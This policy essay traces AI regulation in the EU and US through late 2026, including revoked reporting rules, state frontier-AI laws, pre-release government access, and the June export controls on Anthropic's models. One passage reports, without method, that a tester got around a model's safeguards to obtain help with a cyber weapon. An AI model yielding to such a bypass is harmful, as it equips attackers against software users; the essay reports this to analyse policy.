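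How much the AI Office can check for itself matters more than its headcount, which is a crude measure of expertise. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites outside experts to advise on evaluating models with systemic risk. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, more than two years after the Act came into force.

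On this evidence, Larsen and Küspert were right to worry about a shortage of expertise, although it affected deadlines less than they feared. The Code was late, but enforcement began on the date set in the Act. The shortage is more likely to show when the AI Office has to contest a company's own evaluation of a frontier model, which it has not yet done publicly.

### Influence abroad

The best evidence for a Brussels effect is that large American companies signed the Code. A company usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so safety work done for the EU benefits users elsewhere. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also resembles the EU law, with rules for high-impact uses and safety duties for models above a compute threshold.

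Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the Code existed, and its drafters built on such practices, so companies also influenced the Code. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Virkkunen acknowledged that the US government remains opposed to international regulation. When the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Act has probably changed what some companies document and report, but there is much less evidence that it has changed foreign law.

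The G7 code now has a reporting system, but not the enforcement mechanism that Larsen and Küspert thought it needed. In February 2025 the OECD opened a framework for developers to report how they follow the code, and about twenty organisations took part in the first round. Participation is voluntary and the OECD does not audit the answers, so the EU's Code, which is backed by the Act's fines, now matters more for the largest developers.

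The AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute began the scientific exchange mentioned in the article's footnote. They held a technical dialogue in July 2024 and joined an international network of similar bodies that November. The network continued after the US institute changed its name in 2025, but there is little public record of the direct dialogue since then. In autumn 2026 Virkkunen was still calling for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

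## The US executive order: revocation and what replaced it

Executive Order 14110, the US side of Larsen and Küspert's comparison, was revoked less than a year after they published it. The order consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies, so its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists it as a measure for government rather than the private sector. The main exception required companies to report to the Commerce Department.

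### The reporting duty

Companies that were developing dual-use foundation models, or planning to, had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from attack
- who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how securely
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

Anyone who had or was acquiring a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

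The legal basis was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information to judge whether American industry can support the national defence. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) explains how the Commerce Department connected this to AI. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers and surveillance equipment were starting to use AI models, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable ones, whether those models were reliable and secure, and what an enemy could do with them. This reasoning justifies requiring information from a company but not ordering it to make its model safer, which is probably why the order required only reports.

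Commerce first used the power on 26 January 2024, when it sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September 2024 it proposed making the reporting permanent. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) reproduces the proposed text. Every quarter, a company would have had to declare any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to start within six months. A company planning in April to start a run in September would have had to email Commerce by 15 April. It would then have had 30 days to answer Commerce's questions and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

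In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) pointed out that the proposed rule required little of companies beyond a few emails a year. Bullock thought the rule mattered because Commerce could ask about topics beyond those listed, change its questions as the technology changed, and seek civil or criminal penalties against companies that did not answer. Companies had earlier promised to share safety information, but they could decide what to share and when.

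Critics, including several prominent Republicans, argued that Biden was using an emergency law from the Korean War to control private industry in peacetime. Bullock replied that Congress had since widened the law's definition of national defence to include critical infrastructure and homeland security, and that presidents of both parties had used it for purposes far from arms production, such as supplying California with natural gas in 2000–2001. Bullock has the stronger legal argument. The companies concerned were not preparing to fight the rule, though Anthropic asked for two reports a year rather than four, and OpenAI wanted limits on how the government could use the information.

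Commerce never put the rule into effect. It was still a proposal in November 2024, and the order it was meant to carry out was revoked two months later. There has been no sign since then of a final version or a formal withdrawal.

### What outlived the order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, in an order that also cancelled many of Biden's other measures. This bore out Larsen and Küspert's point that the order could be undone with the "stroke of a pen". Three days later, Executive Order 14179 told agencies to revise or rescind policies based on the old order and to produce an AI action plan within 180 days. The plan was published on 23 July 2025. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it sets out federal policy actions and places no binding obligations on developers.

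Revoking the order did not automatically undo what agencies had already done under it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) noted in February that many of the rules the order had called for were still in place while agencies reviewed them.

The most important survivor was the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its brief, centring it on voluntary standards, American competitiveness and "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had given the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some frontier companies and did not require anyone to publish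 the results. But they gave the government experience in testing frontier models, which it would need in 2026.

The AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, also remains in effect. NIST published it nine months before Biden signed the order, so its survival is poor evidence that the order's work lasted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the framework survives "because it is a standard, not a rule".

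The fate of the AI Diffusion Rule suggests that, even if Commerce had finished its reporting rule in time, the reporting duty would have remained law but gone unenforced. Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 to control exports of advanced chips and model weights. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The law firm Pillsbury advises exporters that the rule is still codified and legally in effect. A finished reporting rule would have taken more work to repeal than the order did, but the new administration could have stopped enforcing it at once.

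### The states and the "roadmap"

Larsen and Küspert expected the order to guide state laws, and California was the first test of this. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's order, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois added a third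 frontier-AI law, SB 315, in July 2026.

California and New York used the order's threshold to decide which companies to regulate, but took little else from it. The order required confidential reports to the federal government, whereas both states require companies to publish their safety plans. This makes the state laws closer to the EU's Code of Practice, which includes safety frameworks and incident reports. The states did not necessarily copy the EU, since the states and the EU could both draw on developers' own frameworks. New York amended its law to resemble California's, which reduced the risk of a patchwork of state rules. By then, California's law was a more useful model than the order for what to require of companies.

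The Trump administration wanted to stop states from regulating AI altogether. In July 2025, Congress declined to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made some federal funding depend on a state's AI laws.

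A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so this approach depends on winning lawsuits or on states fearing losing money. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported soon after the order that state lawmakers in both parties had no plans to stop passing AI laws. The Illinois law, signed seven months after the order, supports that report.

### Voluntary access before release

Federal policy changed direction in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed cybersecurity officials. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

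Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model", meaning one with cyber capabilities above a classified threshold, for up to 30 days. According to the Federal Register text, this period ends when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together for early access so that they can strengthen their defences. News reports usually describe the period as 30 days before release, but the public may get the model later than these partners do. An earlier outline gave the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

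The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. These measures are meant to repair weaknesses before attackers have a model that can exploit them. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer declines to take part or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

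The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Officials therefore cannot use that section to require a licence, but this does not stop them from using powers they already have under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### The June export controls

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company could give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an account by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

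*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of why this was necessary. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards and obtain help with a working cyber weapon. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow way around the safeguards and used it to reveal a handful of minor flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

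The evidence needed to settle this is not public. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI makes such assessments. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to for a letter of this kind.

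Anthropic had other reasons to be suspicious of its treatment. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Still, a genuine security concern and hostility towards the company could both have played a part.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and both models were available again on 1 July.

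### Is using a model an export?

Commerce's letter was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without a public rulemaking. The government had often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

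According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited as legal grounds a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about those services, but that worry does not explain why a Canadian customer needed a licence.

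A larger difficulty is whether Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad types a question into its model. The weights stay on the company's servers and the user receives only an answer. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that giving users remote access to software was a service rather than an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

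The government's best reply is that foreign users might extract much of what makes the model valuable through distillation, without ever seeing its weights. In distillation, a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rule on disclosures to foreigners inside the United States covers only the source code. If that possibility doesn't make the running version a controlled technology, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model one either.

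Rozenshtein also suggests that particular answers, such as working attack code, could count as controlled technology. This might justify filtering those answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole. Commerce's legal case was therefore strongest for Anthropic employees who handled the weights and weakest for ordinary customers, who were nearly all of the people affected. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, so the court may never need to decide the question.

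The June 2026 export controls complicate the contrast in the Brookings article. They show that executive action can be strong even when it is temporary, which is easy to miss in Larsen and Küspert's description of the 2023 order. A letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick took two products off the market worldwide within hours, while Biden's order never stopped a company from releasing anything. The European Commission can also restrict a model, but it has not publicly used that power. Larsen and Küspert were right that executive measures are easy to undo, and the June controls disappeared even faster than the 2023 order. But the order was mild largely because Biden used a law for gathering information. The export control law that Lutnick used was already five years old when Biden signed the order.

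### Licensing without published rules

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to. The administration gave its approval in early July, and a broad launch followed. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the action against Anthropic, no company could treat such a request as optional. The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, made the same charge. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

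Kessler's testimony supports the critics. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, so "licensing" is not the exact word, but a company considering refusal would have had to expect a letter like Anthropic's.

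The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies that used it could share their models with foreign governments.

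The government could reasonably keep the cyber tests secret, because publishing them would help developers train models to pass and might show attackers what to look for. There seems to be much less reason to keep the procedure, the deadlines and the grounds for objecting to a decision secret, and without them outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats rival companies alike. Anthropic's position shows that one can support the power and still object to how officials used it. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against political favouritism.

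### The accord and the bills in Congress

Companies made further voluntary commitments with Trump on 29 September 2026, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start before the standards exist and may at first do little more than check whether companies follow their own policies.

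Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and will take control in January. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

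The MONITOR Act would also require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, which the EU's AI Act does not require for general-purpose models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models cause to third parties through unintended actions. Any of the three bills would give the government's power over frontier models the statutory basis it lacked in June. To become law, a bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
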